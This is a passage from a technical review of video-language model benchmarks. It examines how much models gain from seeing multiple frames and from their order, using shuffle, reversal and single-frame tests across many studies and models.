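| Change of attribute | 38.9 | 36.8 | 42.6 | 81.9 |
| Order of events | 38.7 | 48.0 | 44.3 | 77.5 |
| Direction | 37.6 | 34.9 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Speed | 40.4 | 43.2 | 46.9 | 53.3 |
| Action | 49.7 | 90.8 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| All questions | 41.2 | 51.4 | 54.5 | 72.8 |

Other sizes of Molmo2 and the Qwen3-VL models follow much the same pattern. These are the gains in percentage points, averaged over three Molmo2 models and two Qwen3-VL models:

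| Question type | Multi-frame gain: Molmo2 | Qwen3-VL | Order gain: Molmo2 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of attribute | 46 | 52 | 37 | 37 |
| Order of events | 29 | 21 | 33 | 30 |
| Direction | 17 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Action | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| All questions | 22 | 21 | 17 | 15 |

A question about a change of attribute might ask whether a background turns from pink to blue or from blue to pink. On these questions, one frame does no better than a blank screen. Shuffled frames add only about 6 points for Molmo2-4B, since they show both colours but not which came first, and putting them in order adds another 39. Action questions depend little on coverage or order. Chance accuracy on them is 29%, and Molmo2-4B gets about half right from blank frames and 91% from one frame.

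On speed questions, the models gain from more frames but barely from seeing them in order. Rahman concludes that these questions need several frames but not their sequence. That makes sense for some of them, because a runner who appears in widely spaced places is moving fast whichever frame comes first. But order is needed to tell whether a car is speeding up or slowing down. A model that can't use order will show no gain from it even on questions like that, and Molmo2-4B gets only 53% of the speed questions right with the full video.

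The size of the order gain also depends on how the tester shuffles the frames. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 74.3% on the full video. When the frames were shuffled but the timestamps stayed in place, the model scored 57.9%, so the order gain was 16 points. When each timestamp moved with its frame, the model recovered part of the order from the written times and scored 65.1%, so the gain was only 9 points.

### Benchmarks that barely notice a shuffle

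TempCompass depends on frame order more than most benchmarks do. In their audit of 115 benchmarks, Song and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B on 32 shuffled frames and, separately, on a continuous tenth of each video. Across 51 benchmarks, the models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy with shuffled frames and 78% with a tenth of the video. Across a wider set of 96 benchmarks, the median was 92% with either half of the video.

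These benchmarks evidently depend more on what the frames show than on their order, but the 96% makes order look less important than it is, because it is a share of the whole score, including what a model can get from the text alone. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark with the video and 45% from the text alone. If it keeps 96% of its accuracy when the frames are shuffled, it scores 57.6%, so it loses 2.4 of the 15 points that the video added, or 16%.

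Song and colleagues also looked at 15 benchmarks whose designers say they test temporal reasoning. On six of them, models kept over 90% of their accuracy after the shuffle. Only seven of the 15 had passed the audit's earlier tests, which used text, a single frame or captions. On six of those seven, models lost at least a quarter of their accuracy after the shuffle.

The benchmarks already differed with older models. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, compared the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options when a clip plays forwards and backwards. A larger gap between the two sets of probabilities means that the question depends more on direction. Of the eight benchmarks, TVBench, TempCompass and Vinoground were the most sensitive to direction, while NExT-QA, TemporalBench and VITATECS were among the least.

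A small loss from shuffling can also come from the model's failure to use frame order. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) tested VLMs on clips of facial expressions and found that shuffling the frames moved Qwen3-VL's score on one dataset from 0.551 to 0.554, where 1 is perfect. Video networks without a language model lost heavily from the same shuffle, so the order of the frames did hold useful information. The researchers call their result definitive evidence that the model treats a video as an unordered bag of frames. That is too strong a claim about Qwen3-VL in general, since the same family loses 15 points on TempCompass when the frames are out of order.

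### Removing the decisive moment

A tester can also keep the frames in order and delete the ones that matter. In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the frames for all 1,000 questions in a benchmark about brief events, such as a falling object or a button that flashes after a click. In a separate test on a sample of 300 questions, they marked when each decisive event started and stopped, then removed those frames. Of these events, 88% lasted a second or less. The table gives accuracy in percent.

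| Model | All questions: in order | Shuffled | Loss | Sample of 300: in order | Event removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.3 | 19.4 | 7.9 | 30.7 | 15.7 | 15.0 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 17.8 | 15.4 | 2.4 | 20.7 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.4 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 25.3 | 14.7 | 10.7 |

Shuffling the frames lowered the models' scores by 13% to 29%, and removing the event lowered them by 37% to 49%. The two experiments used different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large for all three models.

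The type of question explains much of the gap. Shuffling the frames made almost no difference on questions about whether a brief event occurred, with all three models getting one or two more of the 135 right when the frames were out of order. On the 40 such questions in the sample, removing the event cut Qwen3.6-27B's correct answers from seven to two. Both shuffling and removing the event lowered accuracy on counting questions. Qwen3.6-27B fell from 21.4% to 11.0% after the shuffle, probably because a ball that bounces three times looks the same in shuffled frames as one that bounces five times.

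Models can answer incorrectly even when they receive the right frames in the right order. Liu and colleagues had people check the frames that open-weight models received at eight frames per second. The checkers judged that the frames contained enough evidence to answer at least 278 of the 300 questions, but the models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly.

### Where a model gets the order from

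An order gain shows that a model uses the sequence, but not whether it gets the sequence from the frames, the timestamps or the position numbers. Molmo2-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B perform similarly on TempCompass, scoring 72.8% and 71.0% with multi-frame gains of 21 and 19 points. Rahman showed that they get the order from different sources.

When the frames stayed in order and only their position numbers were shuffled, Molmo2-4B fell to 55.3%, almost as low as with shuffled frames, while Qwen3-VL-4B fell only to 67.1%. When the frames were shuffled but each kept its original number, Molmo2-4B recovered to 71.5%, but Qwen3-VL-4B only to 61.1%.

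His main experiment puts the frames and the position numbers in direct conflict:

1. Rahman takes TVBench questions whose answer changes in a known way when the clip plays backwards. An object that moves up and to the left, for example, moves down and to the right in reverse.
2. He plays the frames backwards and numbers them afresh. This is an ordinary backwards video, and the position numbers agree with the frames.
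3. He plays the same frames backwards but lets each keep its number from the forward clip. The frames now show one direction and the numbers indicate the other.
4. He compares each answer with the backwards event and with the forward one. A drop in accuracy against the forward answer alone could mean that the model followed the reversed frames or that the conflict merely confused it.

The table shows how often each model named either event on 232 questions about the direction of movement, in percent. Chance accuracy is 25%.

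| Model | Numbers agree: names the backwards event | Numbers conflict: names the backwards event | Numbers conflict: names the forward event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 65 | 5 | 62 |
| Molmo2-8B | 60 | 8 | 67 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63 | 61 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79 | 65 | 5 |

Molmo2 can describe a backwards clip, but when only the position numbers change, it describes the forward event even though the frames still run backwards. Qwen3-VL mostly describes what the frames show. The models differed in the same way on questions about changes of scene. When the frames and numbers conflicted, Molmo2 named the forward change at least 85% of the time, while Qwen3-VL named the backwards one 69% of the time. Rahman also tested the opposite conflict, with forward frames and reversed numbers, on TempCompass questions about changes of attribute. Molmo2-4B dropped from 96.5% to 31.2%, and Qwen3-VL-4B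 only from 94.4% to 86.8%.

An earlier experiment had suggested that position numbers hardly matter. In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) reversed the frames given to Qwen2.5-VL-7B but left the position numbers unchanged. On multiple-choice questions, the probability the model gave the right answer fell by about 15%. Reversing only the numbers lowered it by less than 2%. They attribute this to causal attention, in which each token can use information only from earlier tokens. Later frames can therefore draw on earlier ones but not the reverse, so the model gets information about time from the sequence itself.

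Molmo2, by contrast, lets visual tokens attend to each other in both directions, so position numbers are the main sign of order. Attention can't be the whole explanation, though, because Rahman also tested PerceptionLM, which has causal attention but numbers positions in a single sequence, as Molmo2 does, and its results fell between those of the other two families. When the order cues conflicted, its 1B version named the forward event 72% of the time and the backwards one 19%.

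Rahman's reversal tests used models with at most about 8 billion parameters and created a conflict that doesn't occur in ordinary video, so the results don't predict how often either model fails in normal use. They do affect how to interpret shuffle tests, in which the software usually renumbers the shuffled frames. Molmo2's loss in such a test comes mainly from the new numbers, and numbering the frames differently would nearly eliminate it, even with the frames still out of order.

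### Forwards or backwards

Models can also infer the order of events from general knowledge. Rahman tested models on the 95 TempCompass clips that are recordings played in reverse, with no other manipulation of the clips. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 80% of the questions correctly on the forward clips and 47% on the reversed ones, and Molmo2-4B fell from 79% to 56%. For six of the seven models, 59% to 75% of the errors on reversed clips were the answer that fits the forward clip, compared with about 37% if the errors were random. The models described a building under construction when shown a time-lapse of a building site played backwards, which looks like a demolition.

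The same knowledge can lower the order gain. A model that knows eggs go from raw to fried can put shuffled frames of a frying egg in the right order, so its order gain on that question will be zero even though the video showed the order. Filling a glass and emptying it are about equally common, so the model has much less basis for ordering shuffled frames of either.

In the most direct test, a model must say whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards. Xue and colleagues found in 2025 that nearly all open models gave the same answer whatever the clip, and so scored 50.0% on one set of clips and 51.6% on another, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o scored 52.8% and 54.0%. Xue and colleagues then trained three models with a reward for giving different answers to a clip and its reversed copy, except when the clip looked much the same either way. Qwen2-VL-7B improved to 69.1% and 72.6%, but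 the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B only to 51.4% and 54.8%.

*Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) has since found that video encoders capture the direction of time well, but much of that information is lost on its way into the language model. A model built on this finding beats humans on a benchmark of the task. The clips therefore contained enough information to tell the direction, and the chance-level scores of 2025 came from how developers connected the parts of those models.

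### One frame inside the model

Some researchers give the model the full input but restrict which frames it can use internally. This doesn't measure the same thing as a single-frame test, though the results can look similar.

Shi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B eight frames, which its encoder merged into four. They then blocked attention in five of the language model's dozens of layers at a time, so that in those layers the question's tokens could draw on only one merged frame. Allowing only the first merged frame lowered the probability of the right answer on multiple-choice questions by over 8%, while allowing only the last typically lowered it by under 2%.

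By the time the question's tokens draw on the last frame, that frame's tokens have already taken in information from the earlier frames, so we can't conclude that the last frame alone is enough to answer the questions. Shi and colleagues found that cutting the links between frames did the most damage around layer 10, while cutting the links from the frames to the question did the most around layer 15. The model first combines the frames and then passes the result to the question.

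They also reversed the clips to test whether the last frame holds information about the order of the frames or only their contents, which would be the same in either direction. On yes-or-no questions, the pattern flipped, so that relying on the last frame did the most harm and relying on the first even helped. The last frame therefore holds information that depends on the order of the frames before it.

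Restricting the question to the last frame inside the model lowers accuracy much less than removing the other frames from the input. When Shi and colleagues applied this restriction throughout layers 10 to 20, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.1% on TempCompass and from 75.1% to 71.9% on NExT-QA. In Rahman's runs, removing the other frames lowered newer models' accuracy on TempCompass by about 20 points. The models differ, but a gap this wide is consistent with the last frame's tokens having already absorbed much of the clip's information.

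The Keye-Video Team (2026), in *Video MLLMs Are Implicitly Early In-Fusion*, blocked the links between frames instead. The team gave five open models 16 frames per clip on 160 hard questions from Video-Index, the set that Song and colleagues compiled from questions their attacks couldn't solve. From the first layer up to a depth the team varied, each frame's tokens could use only that frame and the text. Blocking more layers did more damage until about halfway through each model. Extending the block into the upper half changed the share of unaffected answers by at most 3.1 percentage points, so the models seem to combine frames in their lower halves.

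For Gemma 4 26B, the strongest of the five models, the block cut accuracy from 20% to 5% on temporal questions but only from 27.5% to 20% on perception questions. There were only 40 questions of each type, so the temporal result is a fall from eight right answers to two. The five models also scored low without the block, averaging between 7.5% and 20%, partly because the prompt gave only the letters A to D as examples although some questions had up to eight options. The team therefore relied mainly on how often the answers changed, and 20% to 32% of them did when the links were blocked at every layer.

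In a blocked model, the question's tokens can still draw on all 16 frames and their timestamps, so coverage is complete and the model can compare frames at that later stage. Some information may even pass between frames through the timestamps, which the block doesn't cut off. The model loses the ability to relate frames to one another directly. So neither the drop from 20% to 5% nor the 2% loss in Shi and colleagues' experiment measures how much the 15 extra frames are worth.

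Rahman's measurements fit the idea that models build up frame order across their layers. He trained a simple classifier to predict a frame's position in the sequence from the activity inside Qwen3-VL-4B. It was right 27% of the time at layer 3 and 84% at layer 20, compared with about 10% by chance. When he reversed the position numbers, the classifier never got far above chance, but the model lost only about 5 points on TempCompass. The model must have had other ways to follow the order, which the classifier did not pick up.

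### Training a model to use the order

If the gain from correct frame order depends on the model's abilities, training should be able to increase it, but only if the training examples require order. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) reports training that raised accuracy without clear evidence that the model had learned to use order. The training rewarded Qwen3-VL-8B for correct answers about synthetic clips. On 105 questions about computer-generated scenes, accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.9%. Accuracy with no frames at all rose more, from 17.1% to 27.6%, so the whole gain could have come from better guessing. Before training, the model scored 40.0% on shuffled frames, slightly above its score on ordered ones. Across this and other tests, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for the benefit of correct order included zero, although with so few questions the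 intervals were too wide to rule out a benefit of several points.

*ORDO* starts from the training data. If clips of accelerating cars happen to be shorter than clips of braking cars, a model can learn the right labels without following the motion. The method therefore requires the frames, as an unordered set, to give nothing away. In symbols, for two possible answers *c* and *c′* to a question *q*,

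P(*M* | *q*, *c*) = P(*M* | *q*, *c′*),

where *M* is the set of frames without their order. Any model that receives only *M* can then do no better on the pair than always giving the more common answer. The simplest way to meet the condition is to play clips in reverse. A clip of a ball speeding up becomes a clip of a ball slowing down, with exactly the same frames.

The researchers trained models on 4,000 synthetic clips of this kind and of two others that only approximate the condition. Averaged over four motion benchmarks, accuracy rose by 7.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 4.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 5.1 for Molmo2-8B. As a control, they repeated the training with the same clips in shuffled order, and average accuracy changed by less than a point. They then shuffled the frames at test time. The table gives accuracy on TOMATO and TVBench, in percent, with the order gain in points.

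| Model | TOMATO: in order | Shuffled | Order gain | TVBench: in order | Shuffled | Order gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 32.1 | 23.3 | 8.8 | 56.1 | 37.6 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 54.6 | 25.6 | 29.0 | 62.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 33.6 | 24.9 | 8.7 | 53.9 | 41.2 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 48.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 57.4 | 41.2 | 16.2 |

Order matters to the TOMATO questions, but the original models failed to use it, so a shuffle test on those models would have suggested that it mattered little. Further evidence came from TOMATO questions whose answer flips when the clip is reversed. The trained Qwen3.5-9B chose the flipped answer for 54.5% of the reversed clips, compared with 19.9% for the original model. However, after training, the three models' scores fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points on MotionBench, one of the four benchmarks.

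Training had a similar effect on models that judge whether a statement about a video is true. In *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026), shuffling the frames moved the trained models' accuracy on the order of events towards chance, and reversing the frames lowered it below chance.

A model may fail to use frame order because it never works the order out, or because it does but the information doesn't reach its answer. *ORDO* found both cases by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, using 164 clips of things speeding up or slowing down. In the original Qwen3.5-9B, a classifier could tell the two apart 84% of the time from the video tokens in the middle layers, but the model itself chose correctly only 52% of the time, no better than guessing. After training, the model was right 90% of the time. In the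 original Molmo2-8B, the classifiers never did better than 66%. Training also brought that model to 90%, but it first had to learn to represent the change of speed.

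## What is lost on spatial, physical and causal questions?

Benchmarks about space, physics and causes usually come with the claim that their questions can't be answered without following the clip. Cutting each clip to one frame tests that claim, but the result can mean different things. A model may need the other frames and use them, as when it sees the cook take butter from the fridge and answers "butter". It may need them but fail to use them, as when it receives every sampled frame of the stirring and still answers that the spoon didn't move. Or it may not need them because general knowledge is enough. For example, cooks put butter in a pan to melt it, so a model can explain why this cook did so without any pictures.

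| Situation | Text-only or one frame | Full video | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames needed and used | Near chance | Well above chance | |
| Frames needed but not used | Near chance | Near chance | People do well on the same clips |
| Frames not needed | Well above chance | Little higher | Text-only does about as well as one frame |

Most benchmarks contain spatial, physical and causal questions. A low score with the full video can also mean that the model followed the clip but reasoned badly about it.

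### Simulated physics

GRIP-V, which Hanif and colleagues published in November 2026, uses a program to simulate scenes, render them as video clips and compute the answers to questions about them from the simulation data. It covers 40 kinds of scene, including meshed gears, jugs pouring into glasses, toppling block towers and chess pieces that move several at a time. Each kind has 2,500 clips of about eight seconds, with ten questions per clip, for a total of one million questions.

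The questions have five levels of difficulty. Three people answered 7,720 of them. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of the best of eleven open-weight models at each level.

| Level | Example | Flagged as needing motion | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | How many gears are there? | 33 | 95.3 | 81.7 |
| Relations | Does the teal gear turn clockwise? | 91 | 94.1 | 74.8 |
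| Measurement | Which gear is slowest? | 92 | 90.5 | 49.7 |
| Several steps | In which round did a chess piece move illegally? | 95 | 90.4 | 54.6 |
| Counterfactual | Which gears would reverse if the driving gear did? | 87 | 84.2 | 45.0 |

The flag marks the 81% of questions that are about how the clip unfolds, such as which light flashed first, rather than how it ends. To test whether models use the motion, Hanif and colleagues gave five of them only the last frame of each of 1,000 clips, with the same 10,000 questions. The scores below are adjusted for chance, with the baseline at 0. Because of rounding, some gains are 0.1 off the difference between the scores shown.

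| Model | Full clip | Last frame | Gain | Gain on flagged questions | Gain on unflagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 7.6 | 14.7 | 17.3 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.2 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 17.9 | 11.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.9 | 8.8 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 3.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 26.0 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 10.5 | −0.6 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 11.8 | 10.2 | 1.7 | 4.3 | −5.1 |

Given only the last frame of the clip, Qwen3.8-27B loses about half its score and the Gemma models lose nearly two thirds of theirs. Every model loses more on questions flagged as needing motion, which supports the flag, and the Gemma models fall to the baseline on those questions. But the flag doesn't separate the questions cleanly, since Qwen3.8-27B also loses 11.3 points on unflagged ones, perhaps because some of them are about things no longer visible in the last frame.

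The five losses aren't strictly comparable. Refusals to answer from a single frame enlarge the Gemma models' losses, while Molmo2 and InternVideo2.5 see a single frame in finer detail, which probably shrinks theirs. InternVideo2.5 also scores only 11.8 with the whole clip, so its score can't fall far. People answer 91% of the questions correctly, so InternVideo2.5's small gain from the extra frames means that it fails to use them, not that one frame is enough.

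A shuffle test on Gemma-4-31B also roughly separates the loss from coverage and the loss from order. The model scored 8.8 with the last frame, 13.0 with 16 shuffled frames and 23.1 with the same 16 in order, so about 4 points came from coverage and 10 from order. The smaller Gemma-4-12B scored 14.7 with ordered frames and lost only 1.5 points when they were shuffled, so it made little use of frame order.

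On counterfactual questions, most models score near the baseline even with the whole clip. Eight of the eleven score between −1.2 and 6.0 adjusted points. The other three, Molmo2-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL, score between 13.2 and 16.0. A model can follow the clip and still answer wrongly. In one example, Qwen3.6-27B measured a leak correctly but couldn't work out what would have happened without it.

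Models also have trouble detecting events that break a scene's rules. In three of the 40 kinds of scene, some clips contain one illegal event, such as a chess piece sliding through another. Qwen3.6-27B, the best model overall, found none of the 25 illegal chess moves. It nearly always answered that nothing had gone wrong, which made it right on 87% of the clips without a violation. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reported violations much more often and was right on only 14% of the clips without one.

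The test conditions may explain some of the failures. Hanif and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and capped replies at 16 tokens, so the models had almost no room to work out a counterfactual.

### Following a hidden state

In *VideoReasonBench*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) measured how much step-by-step reasoning helps models answer questions about video. Each clip shows 5 to 14 operations that change a state visible only at the start or the end. In one kind of clip, numbered tiles are visible at first, then covers hide the numbers while the tiles slide around. Models must recall the moves, infer the hidden arrangement or predict the result of further moves. Answers are free text, so a lucky guess is very unlikely.

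The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on this benchmark and four others, giving it the full video, the video with a random half removed, only the centre frame, or no picture. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Full video | Half removed | Centre frame | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 79.6 | 73.5 | 59.0 | 40.2 |
| Video-MME | 71.5 | 64.1 | 51.3 | 45.6 |
| MMVU | 70.3 | 69.1 | 60.6 | 44.8 |
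| Video-MMMU | 68.7 | 64.3 | 56.3 | 49.7 |
| VideoReasonBench | 27.4 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that Gemini loses 98% of its VideoReasonBench score with one frame, compared with 28% on Video-MME. These percentages exaggerate the difference between the benchmarks. Adjusted for chance, the multi-frame gain on Video-MME is (71.5 − 51.3)/0.75, or 26.9 points, the same as on VideoReasonBench. The percentage loss is larger on VideoReasonBench because almost none of its questions can be answered from one frame or the text. Hardly any could be answered from the centre frame, because the state is hidden in the middle of the clip.

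Most of the remaining questions need frames that the models don't use. People scored 73.8% on a sample, taking nearly four minutes per question. When the team replaced the video with a written summary of its key information, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 27.4% to 72.2%. It could therefore do most of the reasoning and mainly had trouble reading the moves from the video. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score rose only from 7.2% to 22.3%, so it had trouble with the reasoning as well.

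Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 18.8% to 27.4%. On questions about the state after further moves, which are the closest to GRIP-V's counterfactuals, the score rose less, from 8.8% to 13.8%. Models might score somewhat higher on GRIP-V if they could reason before answering, but this result gives no reason to expect them to match people.

### First-person video

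Designers can choose what a generated clip hides, but with ordinary footage they have to find questions that need the whole video. *Omnia de EgoTempo* (Plizzari, Tonioni and colleagues, 2025) does this with first-person recordings of everyday tasks. Its benchmark, EgoTempo, has 500 free-text questions on clips averaging 45 seconds, with 50 in each of ten categories, such as the sequence of actions, counting and where things are. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, marks the answers.

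The tested models date from 2024, and the best models have since improved greatly on benchmarks such as TVBench. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the gain in percentage points and as a ratio.

| Model | Central frame | Many frames | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.1 | 39.1 | 30.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 40.1 | 27.2 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 15.7 | 28.4 | 12.7 | 1.8 |
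| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 13.1 | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B | 3.3 | 15.7 | 12.4 | 4.8 |

Plizzari and colleagues conclude that newer models show a larger relative improvement from the extra frames, and give 30% for Gemini and 13% for Qwen2-VL. Those figures are differences in percentage points. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, one of the weakest models in the test, had the largest relative improvement because its single-frame score was close to zero. The point differences are more useful, and by that measure Gemini and GPT-4o gained more than twice as much as the other models. "Newer" isn't quite right either, since Qwen2-VL came out after GPT-4o.

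Some of Gemini's lead also comes from the question selection. The team discarded any question that Gemini could answer from a single frame, which lowers the single-frame scores of Gemini models in particular. Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 10.0% with the central frame, no better than with the text alone, whereas Qwen2-VL-72B, which was not used in the filtering, scores 15.7% with one frame. The full-video scores are more reliable evidence that the stronger models used the frames, because Gemini and GPT-4o also lead there by more than 10 points.

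For Gemini 1.5 Flash, coverage mattered more than order. It scored 39.1% with one frame per second and 32.3% with the same frames shuffled, so about 23 of the 30 points came from coverage. The effect of order was concentrated in the categories about order, where shuffling cut accuracy from 42% to 14% on questions about which event came before or after another, and from 36% to 12% on sequences of actions.

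There is no sign that the model used the frames to count repeated actions, such as how often someone opened the fridge. It scored 20% with the text alone, 2% with one frame, 12% with the frames in order and 36% with the frames shuffled, though these figures are noisy because each category had only 50 questions.

The same study has a clear example of a model answering from general knowledge. On EgoTaskQA, an older first-person benchmark, Gemini Flash scored 57.8% with no picture, 40.6% with the central frame and 54.9% with one frame per second. When asked where the juice was before the person drank it, the model could answer "in the cup" without any visual input. The frame sometimes misled it. When asked whether opening something had changed the fridge, the model often answered no because the fridge wasn't in the picture.

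### Events that break the laws of physics

General knowledge helps less when a video contradicts it. In *Video-HOCA*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 809 AI-generated videos of impossible events, such as coffee pouring into a cup without the level rising. They call an anomaly "ontological" if something is wrong with the object itself, as when a chair appears from nowhere, and "causal" if normal things interact wrongly, as when a mug floats up from a table.

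The four tasks are to judge whether a clip is physically plausible, assign a known anomaly to one of nine categories, pick the right description from four, and explain what is wrong. The team tested one model, Qwen3.5-122B, with the middle frame alone and with 16 frames in order or shuffled. Plausibility scores are accuracy in percent. The category and description scores are averages over categories, weighting rare and common ones equally. A language model marks the explanations out of 100.

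| Task | Middle frame | 16 in order | 16 shuffled | Multi-frame gain | Order gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible or not | 80.6 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 7.4 | 0.1 |
| Category, ontological | 39.5 | 45.0 | 44.4 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| Category, causal | 40.2 | 41.0 | 36.8 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Description, ontological | 77.9 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Description, causal | 70.7 | 79.2 | 75.5 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Explanation, ontological | 58.0 | 73.1 | 68.5 | 15.1 | 4.6 |
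| Explanation, causal | 59.0 | 61.4 | 59.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A single frame provides much of the needed information here, partly because many of the anomalies are visible in a still. The team labelled 258 of the 630 videos with a single anomaly as static, meaning one representative frame is enough to judge them. For example, a mug in mid-air looks wrong in any frame, while judging the coffee takes at least two.

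Another weakness of the plausibility task is that all the implausible clips come from video generators and all the plausible ones are real footage. A model that can tell generated images from real ones could score well from one frame without understanding any physics. Liu and colleagues matched the two sets by subject, so the topic shouldn't give the answer away, but they acknowledge that generator artefacts may still influence scores. A minimal pair with both clips from the same generator would remove that clue.

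Reducing the video to one frame lowers the model's score for explaining causal anomalies by 2.4 points, compared with 15.1 for ontological anomalies. This is unexpected, because two thirds of the causal anomalies need motion to detect, compared with about half of the ontological ones. The most likely reason is that the model explains causal anomalies poorly even with all 16 frames, so its score has little room to fall. It scores 61.4 on them, while people score 81.4 across both groups. A quarter of the marks also go to describing the scene, which a single frame often allows.

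Raising the number of frames from 16 to 64 didn't help four other models. The overall scores of two fell by at least 3 points, and those of the other two barely changed.

### Why, what next and what if

Causal questions about ordinary videos are easier to guess from one frame than questions about impossible events. On NExT-QA, Buch and colleagues' one-frame probe had already beaten a video model on causal questions. In *Omni-RGPT*, Heo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of frame count on Causal-VidQA, a multiple-choice benchmark with four kinds of question. Description questions ask what is happening, explanation questions why, prediction questions what will happen next, and counterfactual questions what would happen if something were different. For prediction and counterfactual questions, the model must choose both the right answer and the right reason for it.

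Their model, Omni-RGPT, trained on four frames per video. The table gives its accuracy in percent with four frames or fewer.

| Frames | Description | Explanation | Prediction | Counterfactual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 76.9 | 64.3 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 63.9 | 77.2 |
| 2 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 75.3 | 62.2 | 76.3 |
| 1 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 71.7 | 59.9 | 74.3 |
| Loss from 4 to 1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

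Heo and colleagues conclude that temporal information is important for prediction and counterfactual questions. The losses support this, but part of the difference may come from the scoring. With four frames, the model picks the right answer to 84.2% of prediction questions and the right reason for 85.4%, but gets both right on 76.9%. A loss of two or three points on each choice could add up to a 5-point loss on the pair, even if using one frame hurt prediction barely more than explanation.

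The model loses little with one frame, keeping 93% of its four-frame score even on the two hardest kinds of question. It was also trained on Causal-VidQA's training questions, so it could have learned which answers and reasons tend to be right. The comparison has no text-only run, so it is unclear how much of the 74.3% depends on the frame and how much on knowledge. Four frames is also a small number, and the loss might be larger for a model given more of the clip.

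On GRIP-V, the best model answers 45% of counterfactual questions correctly and people answer 84%, whereas on Causal-VidQA counterfactual reasoning looks nearly solved with a single frame. The two benchmarks test different things. A model can use what it has learned from similar scenes to predict what would happen if a person in a street scene slipped, but the result of reversing one gear in a particular gear train depends on that train.

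### Rooms, distances and directions

Using a single frame should reduce accuracy most on spatial questions about a room, because no one frame shows the whole room. On EgoTools-Bench, spatial questions did gain the most from multiple frames. The most widely used test of indoor spatial reasoning is VSI-Bench, which *ViSRA* (2026) describes as over 5,000 questions on walk-through videos of scanned indoor spaces. Some questions ask for a number, such as the size of an object or the distance between two objects, and give partial credit for close answers. Others are multiple-choice questions about directions, routes or the order in which objects appear.

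Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cambrian-S*, tested the benchmark on an upgraded version of Cambrian-1, which was trained on images but not video. They wanted to learn what the questions require, apart from the abilities of a video model.

| Input | VSI-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Chance | 34.0 |
| Text-only | 17.4 |
| Middle frame | 20.4 |
| Written captions of 32 frames | 21.8 |
| 32 frames | 25.8 |

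The multi-frame gain is 5.4 points, but every score is below chance, so the gain can't be used to judge how much the questions depend on the video. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the need for real video perception and targeted training. Training did make a large difference, with a later model of theirs scoring 63.2 after training on a large set of spatial questions. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reports 59.8 for Qwen3-VL-32B with 64 frames, ranging from 48.7 on route planning to 73.9 on object size.

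A single-frame run on one of these stronger models would be far more informative than the run on Cambrian-1. On size questions, general knowledge is likely to make up for some of the missing frames, since beds and doors come in standard sizes. When Yang and colleagues left measurement questions out of the training set, their model's score on object size fell from 71.4 to 31.1. Training on those questions may have taught the model to measure objects in the video, or only what size objects usually are and how to state it. Running the trained model on text alone would help show which.

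Models can score well above chance from knowledge alone in at least one other spatial test. *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025) uses pictures from several cameras instead of video. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.8% with the pictures and 53.8% without them. The text-only score was 16.4 points above chance, and the pictures added only 5 more.

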